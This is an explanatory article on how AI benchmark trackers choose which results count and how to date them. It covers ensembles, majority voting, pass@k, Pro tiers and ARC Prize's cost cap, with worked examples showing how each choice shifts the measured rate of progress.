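# Eligibility rules and dating conventions for state-of-the-art results in AI trend datasets

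## How a benchmark trend line is built

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model (a trained system such as GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet) attempts the tasks, and its score is usually the share it gets right. A single score is weak evidence about progress, so several organisations collect scores from many models over many years, date each one, and plot the best scores against time. An organisation or database that does this is called a tracker. The state of the art (SOTA) at a given date is the best score up to then among the results the tracker admits. The slope of a line through successive SOTA scores is the usual measure of how fast AI is improving.

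The tracker that builds a trend line has to decide which results count and what date to give each one. Its eligibility rule may be unwritten. These bookkeeping choices aren't visible in the finished graph, but they can move the line a good deal, even if the benchmark itself is perfect.

### Two measures of progress

A single benchmark stops measuring improvement once models answer nearly every question correctly. The two trend measures that matter most here avoid this problem in different ways.

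The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the work of the research group Epoch AI, which merges scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Wherever the same models have results on several benchmarks, a comparison of those results shows which benchmarks are harder, and a model earns a higher index value by doing well on the hard ones. A smaller mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows the principle. There, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

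p = σ(a(θ − b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A fitting procedure looks for the values of θ, a and b that best match all the recorded answers at once, which is how two models that nobody ever ran on the same test can end up on the same scale.

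The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it regards a single value as meaningless in isolation. Differences between values are meaningful, and in theory an increase from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Because the procedure fits all the data jointly, new results can also slightly change the value of an old model that nobody has retested.

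The other measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in units of human working time. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of each task. The model then attempts the same tasks, and a logistic curve relates its success to their length:

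p = σ(β(log h − log m)).

Here m is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When m equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at around 15, which implies a β close to 1. If β is exactly 1, the odds of success are h/m, so a model has odds of one to four, or a 20% chance, on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon.

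By March 2026 the time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works alone, and models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The confidence interval around one model's horizon often spans a factor of two in both directions. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

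### From a result to a rate

A benchmark trend line is built from candidate results, each of which is a reported score for a model run in a particular way. For the ECI, these results come from Epoch AI's own runs, independently run leaderboards and model developers. Developers have a reason to publish their most flattering scores, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this could bias the index. It relies on the other two sources to reduce the effect, because they report scores whatever the outcome.

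The next step is to decide which models are eligible. The ECI, for example, explicitly requires a model to have results on at least four benchmarks. Models can also be missing from a trend line because evaluators lack the staff to measure them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which gives the organisation's current figures, covers public models and warns readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable ones. After the May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models with no published horizon.

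An eligible model may still have a dozen scores, one for each configuration in which it was run. Configurations differ in settings such as reasoning effort, number of attempts, and available tools. A plot with one point per model can use only one of these scores. METR tries each model on a small development set, picks the surrounding software (the scaffold) that suits it, and then launches six independent runs per task on the larger test set. The resulting point describes the model in a setup METR tuned for it, which is useful to know but is not the same as comparing all models under identical conditions.

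The dataset's maintainers must then choose which date to record for the result, because its paper, announcement and public release can be months apart.

Once every result i has a score sᵢ and a date dᵢ, the frontier at time t is the highest eligible score so far:

F(t) = max { sᵢ : i is eligible and dᵢ ≤ t }.

The plot of F(t) is a staircase that jumps when a new record arrives, stays flat in between, and never comes down. If the scores stay fixed, admitting one more result or moving a result to an earlier date can raise F(t) but cannot lower it. So a permissive tracker's frontier is always at least as high as a strict one's. The slope, however, can become steeper or shallower.

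To get a rate, the tracker fits a line to the records. The simplest is y = a + bt, where b is the slope in points per year. For example, in a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the ECI records of reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI used only models that beat every earlier release in their group, which is one of several ways to choose the points. The slopes were 14 points per year for reasoning models and 6 for the rest.

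The trend line in that analysis is much smoother than the series of records it is fitted to. The reasoning records run from o1-mini, at 136.6 in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 on 9 June 2026. That rise averages 14.9 points a year, slightly more than the fitted slope, because the fitted line also takes account of the records in between. Some of those records were set by very small margins. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it scored 150.3 against GPT-5's 150.0, though its 90% interval runs from 148.9 to 152.5. No model in the data released between 9 June and 13 August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, so the frontier was flat for two months while the line, extended past its last record, rose to 164.5.

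Time horizons grow exponentially, so METR fits the trend line to the logarithm of the horizon h over time t: log h = a + bt. The doubling time is then log 2 / b. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, which means horizons grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year.

Successive doublings of a time horizon can differ in difficulty even when the doubling time is constant. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

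When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year would mean one about every ten months. The relationship may have changed since then.

Errors in the measurements usually affect a trend line's slope less than its individual points. Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor shifts all the logarithms equally, so the line moves without changing slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through to the final results. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.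 The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still change more if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because the error would then be larger at one end of the scale than at the other. The data did not allow ErnestScribbler to test for this bias.

An eligibility rule that lowers every model's score by four points, or a dating convention that dates every model three months later, doesn't change the measured rate of improvement. The rate changes when the effect is uneven, for instance when it is larger for recent models than for old ones.

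### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark, scored out of 100, has four results. Model A scores 50 in January 2024. B scores 60 in July 2024, but B is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, or several runs of one model, into one answer. C, a single model, scores 58 in October 2024. D scores 70. Its developer announces it in January 2025 and releases it to the public in July 2025.

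If a tracker includes every result and dates each one by its announcement, the records are A, B and D. C scores two points below B, so it is not part of the frontier. The frontier rises 20 points in the 12 months from the first record to the last.

A tracker that excludes ensembles and uses release dates drops B, so C becomes a record, and it dates D six months later. The rise is still 20 points, but it now takes 18 months, or 13.3 points a year. The rate is a third lower even though the test results are the same.

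The two changes have different effects, so the table gives the rate for each combination of rules, calculated first from the end points alone and then from a least-squares line through the three records.

| Ensembles | Date used | Records | First to last record (points a year) | Fitted line (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Announcement | A, B, D | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Excluded | Announcement | A, C, D | 20.0 | 17.8 |
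| Admitted | Release | A, B, D | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Excluded | Release | A, C, D | 13.3 | 13.3 |

The slope from the first record to the last depends only on the dating rule, because A and D are the first and last records under any of these rules. The ensemble rule does change the slope of the fitted line, but not in a consistent direction. Under announcement dates, dropping B lowers the slope because its replacement, C, falls in the second half of the period, where a low point flattens the line. Under release dates, dropping B raises the slope slightly because it removes a high point from the first half, where a high point flattens the line.

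Eligibility rules affect the level of the frontier more than its slope. In March 2025, F(t) is 70 on the permissive tracker and 58 on the strict one. The gap closes in July, when D comes out.

### What a frontier can answer

Both of these trackers are correct, but they measure different things, so anyone using the line needs to know what it measures.

A frontier can show the best result anyone has achieved. It should then include ensembles, very expensive runs and models never released outside the company that built them, and date each result to the earliest point at which it is known to have existed. In the example, this frontier is at 70 in March 2025.

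Someone choosing a product, or studying how AI affects working life, more likely wants to know what the public can use. In that case, D does not belong on the frontier before July 2025. B is harder to classify. If its component models are on sale, anyone willing to do the work can reassemble it, and the frontier score for March is 60 rather than 58.

A third option is to count only results available within a fixed budget. Suppose A and C cost one dollar per question, B costs ten and D twenty, and the tracker sets a ceiling of five. Only A and C qualify. The frontier rises 8 points in nine months, or 10.7 a year, and then stays at 58 until someone offers a better score for less than five dollars per question. If D's price later drops below the ceiling, the tracker uses the date of that drop rather than the date D was announced or released.

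Actual trackers sometimes mix the question of what people can use with the question of what anyone has achieved. METR's results page covers public models, and its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also draws on evaluations of public models. That eligibility rule suits the first question. But Kwa and colleagues dated each model by its developer's first public announcement, which better suits the second. The mismatch is harmless when a model goes on sale the day its developer announces it, but for a model like D it shifts the date by six months.

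There is some evidence that the choice of question affects real trends too. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures. The ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index all sped up when reasoning models arrived. The fourth, an index from the benchmark WeirdML V2, did not, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML V2 gives every model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. That may well be the reason, but the index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

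## Ensembles, voting and repeated attempts

WeirdML V2 gives every model five attempts, so no model gets an advantage from extra tries. Many other benchmarks let whoever runs the test choose the number of attempts, so a developer can raise a score without building a better model. Averaging several models usually raises the score, as does asking one model the same question many times and combining the answers. Trackers had to deal with such results long before chatbots existed.

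### Contest entries and early leaderboards

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs whose organisers ran a yearly image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2017. In the classification task, a program chose five labels for each picture from a set of 1,000, and the picture counted as an error if none was right. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* ranks single models and ensembles in one list. Clarifai, the company that came first, had an error of 12.5% with a single model and 11.7% with an average of several models trained on the same data. Its winning entry reached 11.2% but included a model trained on 5,000 categories, so part of the further improvement probably came from extra data rather than averaging. A New York University team reduced its error from 15.7% with one network to 14.2% with seven networks voting. Separately trained networks make partly different mistakes, so when one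 is wrong, the others often outvote it.

By the last contest, the organisers allowed each team one result per algorithm, for up to five algorithms, and did not count a change of parameters as a new algorithm (ImageNet, 2017). They split entries into two tracks by training data but had no separate track for single models, so the best-known result from the contest is an ensemble's. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, combined several networks to win that year's classification task with an error of 3.57%. In the 2017 ImageNet results, one team had an error of 6.5% with a single model and 4.6% with its best ensemble. That difference of nearly two points is large compared with a winning error of 3.57%, so it is a significant mistake to plot 3.57% as the error of one network.

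Teams could also gain by submitting to the leaderboard many times. If a group submits fifty slightly different systems and publishes the best, it has chosen that system by its test score, so part of the winning margin is luck. ImageNet (2015) limited each group to two submissions a week for this reason, and announced in May 2015 that one group had got round the limit.

SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark from Stanford University, handled ensembles better. Its leaderboard also ranked all entries together, but most were labeled "ensemble" or "single model". Many teams submitted both, so readers can compare the two versions of the same system. The scores below are exact match on SQuAD 1.1, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

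| System | Date | Ensemble | Single model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Coattention Networks | November 2016 | 71.62 | 66.23 | 5.39 |
| Interactive AoA Reader | July 2017 | 77.85 | 73.64 | 4.21 |
| r-net+ | January 2018 | 82.65 | 79.90 | 2.75 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 87.43 | 85.08 | 2.35 |

The gap between ensemble and single-model scores shrank as the systems improved, so excluding ensembles lowered the early records more than the late ones and made progress look about a fifth faster. The first and last systems in the table each held both the overall and the single-model record when they arrived. Between those two dates, the frontier rose 8.2 points a year with ensembles included and 9.8 points a year with single models only.

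The labels also change the date of a milestone. Stanford measured human performance at 82.30 on exact match. The first ensemble to pass it, r-net+, did so on 3 January 2018, and the first single model followed four months later, on 9 May. On the leaderboard's other measure, F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, the same two events were nine days apart, on 26 September and 5 October 2018. The second gap was short because BERT arrived then and could pass the human score without averaging.

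### Votes, selectors and pass@k

A single language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually generates text partly at random, so a developer no longer needs several models to get several answers. There are three common ways to turn k attempts into one score.

A majority vote, written maj@k or cons@k (for "consensus"), scores the most common answer among k attempts. Best-of-k uses a selector, such as a second model or a scoring rule, to pick one attempt to submit. Pass@k counts the question as solved if at least one attempt is correct, even if no one could have identified which one.

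Take a question with two possible answers, and a model that gives the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. For an odd number of attempts,

P(majority is right) = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of k. Let p be 0.6 and k be 5. The chances of exactly three, four and five right answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. Pass@5 fails only if all five attempts are wrong, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or 1%.

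| Chance per attempt | One attempt | Majority of five | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 92% |

The middle row shows why pass@k means so little on a multiple-choice test. Flipping a coin to answer two-answer questions gives a pass@5 of 97%, but voting over the flips cannot raise expected accuracy above 50%.

Best-of-k accuracy depends on the selector. In the 60% case, five attempts include both answers 91% of the time. The selector must choose correctly in at least 57% of those cases to match a single attempt, and in 66% to match the vote. A selector that chooses between the two answers at random is right 53% of the time overall, which is worse than a single attempt, because it ignores how often each answer came up.

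*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how far apart these scores can be for one model. Its benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems, and a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. A version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample each. When the researchers drew 100 samples per problem and submitted the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability per token, the score was 44.5%. At least one of the 100 samples was correct for 77.5% of the problems, so this selection method achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement over a single sample. The paper describes pass@k as the best of k samples picked by an oracle that already knows the tests, and closing the remaining 33-point gap would require such an oracle.

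Estimating pass@k takes some care. Making exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives the right value on average, but it is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of samples for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks that contain no correct sample. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252 and the estimate is 78%. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives 67%. That shortcut is biased, and the bias is downwards.

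Two pass@k figures can also come from different configurations. One of the smaller Codex models did best on pass@1 at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and on pass@100 at 0.8. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which lowers the success rate of a single attempt but raises the chance that at least one of many succeeds.

### When voting lowers a score

In the bottom row of the table above, a vote does worse than a single attempt. When the wrong answer is more likely than the right one, adding votes makes the wrong one more certain to win. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than a 50% chance per attempt, as long as it is more likely than any single wrong answer. If the right answer has a 40% chance and three wrong ones have 20% each, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the right one.

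Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question easy if enough votes would settle on the right answer, and hard if they would settle on a wrong one. On a benchmark with both kinds, the score can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30%. One attempt scores 68%. A vote of five scores 75%, and a vote of nine scores 77%, the maximum. By 101 votes the score is back to about 71%, because accuracy on the easy questions has little room to rise while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Chen and colleagues saw this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions, averaging over 1,000 runs.

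*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives a newer example, in which a model judged whether a piece of work met each of a list of criteria. On about a fifth of the criteria, a single call was usually wrong. Accuracy on those criteria was 10.5% with one vote, 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The fall is real, but the 0% is partly a result of how the researchers grouped the criteria. They sorted them by how often nine calls had been right, and this group included only criteria with fewer than five correct calls, so a majority vote of nine could not be correct.

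The calculations so far also assume that attempts at a question are independent and that the chance of success on each question is known, but a benchmark average doesn't show those chances. Suppose two models both score 60% on a test made of two-answer questions. The first has a 60% chance on every question, and a vote of five raises its score to 68%. The second always gets the same 60% of the questions right, so its score stays at 60% with voting, as does its pass@5. Running each model twice would distinguish them, because the first would answer correctly both times on 36% of questions and the second on 60%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) uses the single-call success rate and the rate of two correct answers to bound how much a vote of any given size could add. When repeated calls are highly correlated, voting may add almost nothing.

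In *Aviary* (2024), voting added about 20 points for tool-using agents on two multiple-choice biology benchmarks, after the researchers had discarded unfinished runs and answers of "unsure". The same model without tools gained about 10. A tracker therefore can't correct for voting by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the same procedure may add 20 points to one system's score, add nothing to another's, and lower a third's.

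### Two disputes over unlike comparisons

Comparing scores based on different numbers of attempts can reverse a ranking. In the Codex paper by Chen and colleagues, GPT-J beats the smaller GPT-Neo on both pass@1 (11.6% to 6.4%) and pass@100 (27.7% to 21.3%). Comparing GPT-Neo's pass@100 with GPT-J's pass@1 would make GPT-Neo appear to score nearly twice as high.

Milder versions of that comparison have appeared at major launches. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and set this beside a score of 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini had answered each question 32 times. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a majority vote, though Google's version accepted the majority answer only if enough of the answers agreed, and otherwise used one direct answer. GPT-4's score was "5-shot", meaning that the prompt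 contained five solved examples and the model answered once. Google's technical report also gave Gemini's 5-shot score and GPT-4's score with 32 answers per question.

| Model | 5-shot, one answer | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

On MMLU, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points when each model gave a single answer, but Gemini Ultra led by 2.7 points when each used 32 samples. The models also wrote out their reasoning in the 32-sample runs, so the two settings differ in more than the number of samples. A tracker that copied the headline numbers would have recorded a 3.6-point rise in the frontier. With 32 samples for both models the rise is 2.7 points, and with one answer for both there is no new record. Google also presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, putting the experts' score at 89.8%. As with SQuAD,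 the first system to pass the human score needed more than one answer to do so.

The second dispute was about how xAI charted Grok 3's scores when it launched the model in February 2025. The bar charts covered mathematics and science tests, including the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The solid part of each Grok bar showed the single-answer score, and a lighter extension on top showed cons@64, the score from a majority vote over 64 answers. The bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high had no extension. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out their model's cons@64 score. On single answers to the 2025 AIME, o3-mini-high scored higher than Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that OpenAI had drawn similar charts. OpenAI had done so when it announced o1 in September 2024, but those charts compared only its own models.

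The shading itself was fine, since it gave readers two numbers where most launch charts give one, and a careful tracker could have copied the solid bars. The mistake was comparing the top of one company's bar with the top of another's. This matters more now that trackers depend on company announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, studied 139 model releases from 2025 and concluded that press releases and blog posts now largely define the state of the art. Their own dataset files "HumanEval Pass@1" and plain "HumanEval" under one benchmark. That is harmless when counting the benchmarks companies mention, but a tracker that merged scores the same way would lose track of how many attempts each score allowed.

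### Parallel attempts sold as one product

In the Gemini and Grok disputes, it was at least clear that the vote was applied to a model from outside. This became harder to see once companies began selling combined systems that take one question and return one answer. OpenAI introduced o1 pro mode in December 2024 for subscribers paying $200 a month, as a version of o1 that spends more computation on each answer. When it launched GPT-5 Pro in 2025, it said the system used parallel test-time compute. Google's Deep Think mode for Gemini works on several ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same problem and has them compare results.

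Such a product resembles an ensemble internally but appears to users as a single model. Its score is closer to a vote or a best-of-k than to a pass@k, because the system must choose an answer without seeing the answer key. The number of attempts is hidden.

Epoch AI treats OpenAI's Pro tiers as separate models. In its data of 1 September 2026, these tiers set 5 of the 13 ECI records since reasoning models arrived. Gemini 3 Pro also holds a record, but it is an ordinary model despite its name. The index has no row for Deep Think or Grok Heavy. The table compares each record-setting Pro tier with the standard model of the same generation.

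| Standard model | ECI | Pro tier | ECI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.06 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 150.00 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.31 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.49 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 2.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.67 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 3.04 |

The 90% intervals overlap in every pair where both members have one, and the two members may not have been evaluated on the same benchmarks, so any single gap is weak evidence. The growth in the gap from under half a point to three points is more interesting, because on SQuAD ensembles mattered less over time. If the growth is real, including Pro tiers makes the recent trend steeper.

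GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro have separate rows because Epoch AI merges results only from models with the same name and release day, and these two were released on the same day under different names. When it merges results, it takes the highest score on each benchmark across evaluation settings such as thinking effort, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. If OpenAI had sold the Pro tier as GPT-5.5's highest effort setting, the rule would have merged the two, and the table would show no gap between them. The rule does not exclude Deep Think or Grok Heavy. Either could be missing because it has fewer than the four scores required.

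Taking the highest score across settings is a mild form of best-of-k that uses the benchmark's answer key to select the result. If a model has five equally good effort settings and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will be 2.3 points too high on average. The actual bias should be smaller because real settings differ in quality, but it would grow over time because recent models tend to have more settings than older ones.

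Repeated runs don't always inflate a score. Epoch AI tests most models 8 or 16 times on the benchmarks it runs itself and reports the mean. The mean of 16 runs estimates the same quantity as a single run with less noise, while a vote over those runs would measure the accuracy of the combined answer. The two are easy to confuse in a spreadsheet that lists both as "16 samples". METR's six runs per task are also separate attempts, not one combined answer.

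There is some evidence that variants of this kind do not create the acceleration Epoch AI found in April 2026. Epoch AI repeated that analysis using only mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants, and its main conclusions held. However, Epoch AI did not say whether a Pro tier counts as a minor variant, and the analysis could not include the largest gap in the table, GPT-5.5's, which came a week after the report.

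### Whether a tracker should admit them

The best argument for admitting Pro, Deep Think and Heavy tiers is that people can buy them, however they work internally. Outsiders also can't tell whether a product uses parallel attempts unless the company discloses it, so a rule against them would mostly penalise companies that describe their products openly. An ordinary reasoning model may also try three approaches in one long train of thought, drop two and answer with the third. It's hard to say why that should count as one attempt when three parallel trains of thought count as three.

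However, the effort behind each answer is unequal, and a frontier that includes these tiers mixes progress from better models with progress from more attempts per question. Older models rarely had the benefit of extra attempts. GPT-4 has no Pro tier in the ECI, though anyone could have sampled it several times and taken a vote among its answers in 2023. In *Aviary*, a small model with several samples beat an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then a frontier model, when the Sonnet agent had only one sample. The small model fell behind again once the Sonnet agent also used voting.

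The objection is serious for a line meant to show how fast models improve, but much less so for one that shows what people can use. To show model improvement, a tracker can keep the standard model and the parallel tier on separate lines, which OpenAI's naming makes easy. Pass@k belongs on neither line unless the user also has the oracle that identifies correct answers. A programmer with a complete set of tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can discard 99 failures and keep the one success. But someone using Codex for autocomplete, an example from the paper by Chen and colleagues, has no tests to run and wants a single suggestion.

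Giving every system the same number of attempts would be even fairer, but a tracker can do this only where it controls the attempts. It can request one sample or 64 from a standard model, and it knows that OpenAI's o3 used 1,024 samples per task in one run because the organisers published the number. For a Pro tier, it can see only the price, the waiting time and sometimes the number of tokens billed.

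## Limits on spending at test time

Price is a crude measure of the computation used to produce an answer, but companies usually publish it, and it applies whether a model generates one long chain of reasoning or many in parallel. A tracker can use price to choose among a model's configurations or to exclude results that cost too much.

### One model, several scores

Reasoning models tend to do better when they can write more before answering, and developers let customers set how much the models can write. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, so more reasoning costs more. In an older dataset, Epoch AI listed four settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each with a different limit on reasoning tokens.

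| Reasoning budget | Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 136.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 47% | 138.3 |
| 32,000 tokens | 53% | 139.1 |
| 64,000 tokens | 58% | 139.2 |

The first 16,000 tokens added 25 points on Mock AIME, while the last 32,000 added five and barely changed the ECI. When scores like these are plotted against cost, the curve rises steeply and then flattens. More effort doesn't always help. In the same data, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high, a difference too small to be meaningful.

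A tracker that plots one point per model has to choose that point from this curve. It can take the best score at any setting, compare all models at the same setting, or take the best score below some cost. The choice can affect the measured rate of progress as well as the score level, as it does for two Claude models released 217 days apart.

| Rule | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ECI points a year |
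|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 136.2 | 138.1 | 3.1 |
| 32,000 tokens | 139.1 | 142.5 | 5.8 |
| Best score on each benchmark | 141.8 | 146.9 | 8.6 |

The rate nearly doubles between the top two rows because the newer model gains 4.4 points from reasoning, while the older one gains 2.9. The bottom row comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. By then the index also included more benchmarks, so the selection rule explains only part of the further rise. Two models from one company are limited evidence, but they show that using a fixed setting can affect the measured rate.

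A model's top reasoning setting isn't really a fixed limit on computation. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, the top setting listed is "high" for GPT-5, "xhigh" for GPT-5.2, a budget of 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5, and "max" for Claude Opus 4.6. "High" may not mean the same amount of computation at two companies, or in two generations of one company's models. Results with reasoning switched off are easier to compare, but few people with a hard problem would use models that way.

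Epoch AI used to calculate a separate ECI for each setting. In 2026 it switched to one value per model, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 now has the same ECI in every row of the data, with or without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives the current rule, which is the best-score rule described earlier. It applies across inference providers (the companies that host a model) as well as reasoning settings.

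The best-score rule can give a model a combination of scores that no single effort setting achieved. In the older data, o4-mini scored 19% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, at medium effort and 17% at high effort. The rule would take the 19% even if high effort gave higher scores on every other benchmark, regardless of what each setting costs.

### ARC Prize's cap

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets a limit on cost. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

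With unlimited computing power, a program could solve ARC-AGI puzzles by trying combinations of simple operations until one fitted the examples. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives this as the reason for compute limits, since the organisation regards efficiency as part of intelligence. Its prize competition restricted computing power and barred internet access, which excluded models such as GPT-4o. The public leaderboard accepted these models and set a cost limit of $10,000 in place of the compute limit.

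ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* still applies the $10,000 limit to each run on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize doesn't publish these tasks, but it does send them to the companies' servers during a test. To measure cost, it counts the retail price of the tokens, not what the company pays to produce them. Each score comes from a single run. ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels and promises to explain any level it leaves out.

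The chart on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also plots score against cost per task and connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels. Readers can see how a model's score changes with cost, but only up to the cap, because the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

A fixed limit per run allows more spending per task on a short test than on a long one. A $10,000 limit allows $100 per task on a test of 100 tasks and $25 per task on a test of 400. Both are far above the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize has paid people to solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The prize competition is much stricter, giving entrants $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

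Testing a model once keeps evaluation affordable but makes small leads unreliable. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the standard error of one run is 3 percentage points. Averaging 16 runs, as Epoch AI does for most models on some of its own benchmarks, would cut the error to 0.75 points but cost 16 times as much.

ARC Prize's cap also affects other trackers. Epoch AI says it takes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 scores from external leaderboards, so the ECI relies on a source with a spending limit for these two benchmarks, although it has no limit of its own.

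### The o3 preview

The cap's most important test came on 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize had tested an unreleased version of the model on ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of computation chosen by OpenAI, and it reported the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
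| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

Both semi-private scores were far above the 5% that GPT-4o had scored earlier that year. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one. Both used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Each doubling of the number of samples added 1.6 points on average.

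ARC Prize ranked the 75.7% result first on its public leaderboard. It also published the 87.5% result, but as a run over the limit.

OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training set. Those tasks are meant for developers to use, and the semi-private tasks are different. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the score depended on it.

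On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3, and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was not the model tested in December. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, the released model was smaller, had a different architecture and used less computation. It also accepted images, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI data. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. The drop from 75.7% can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

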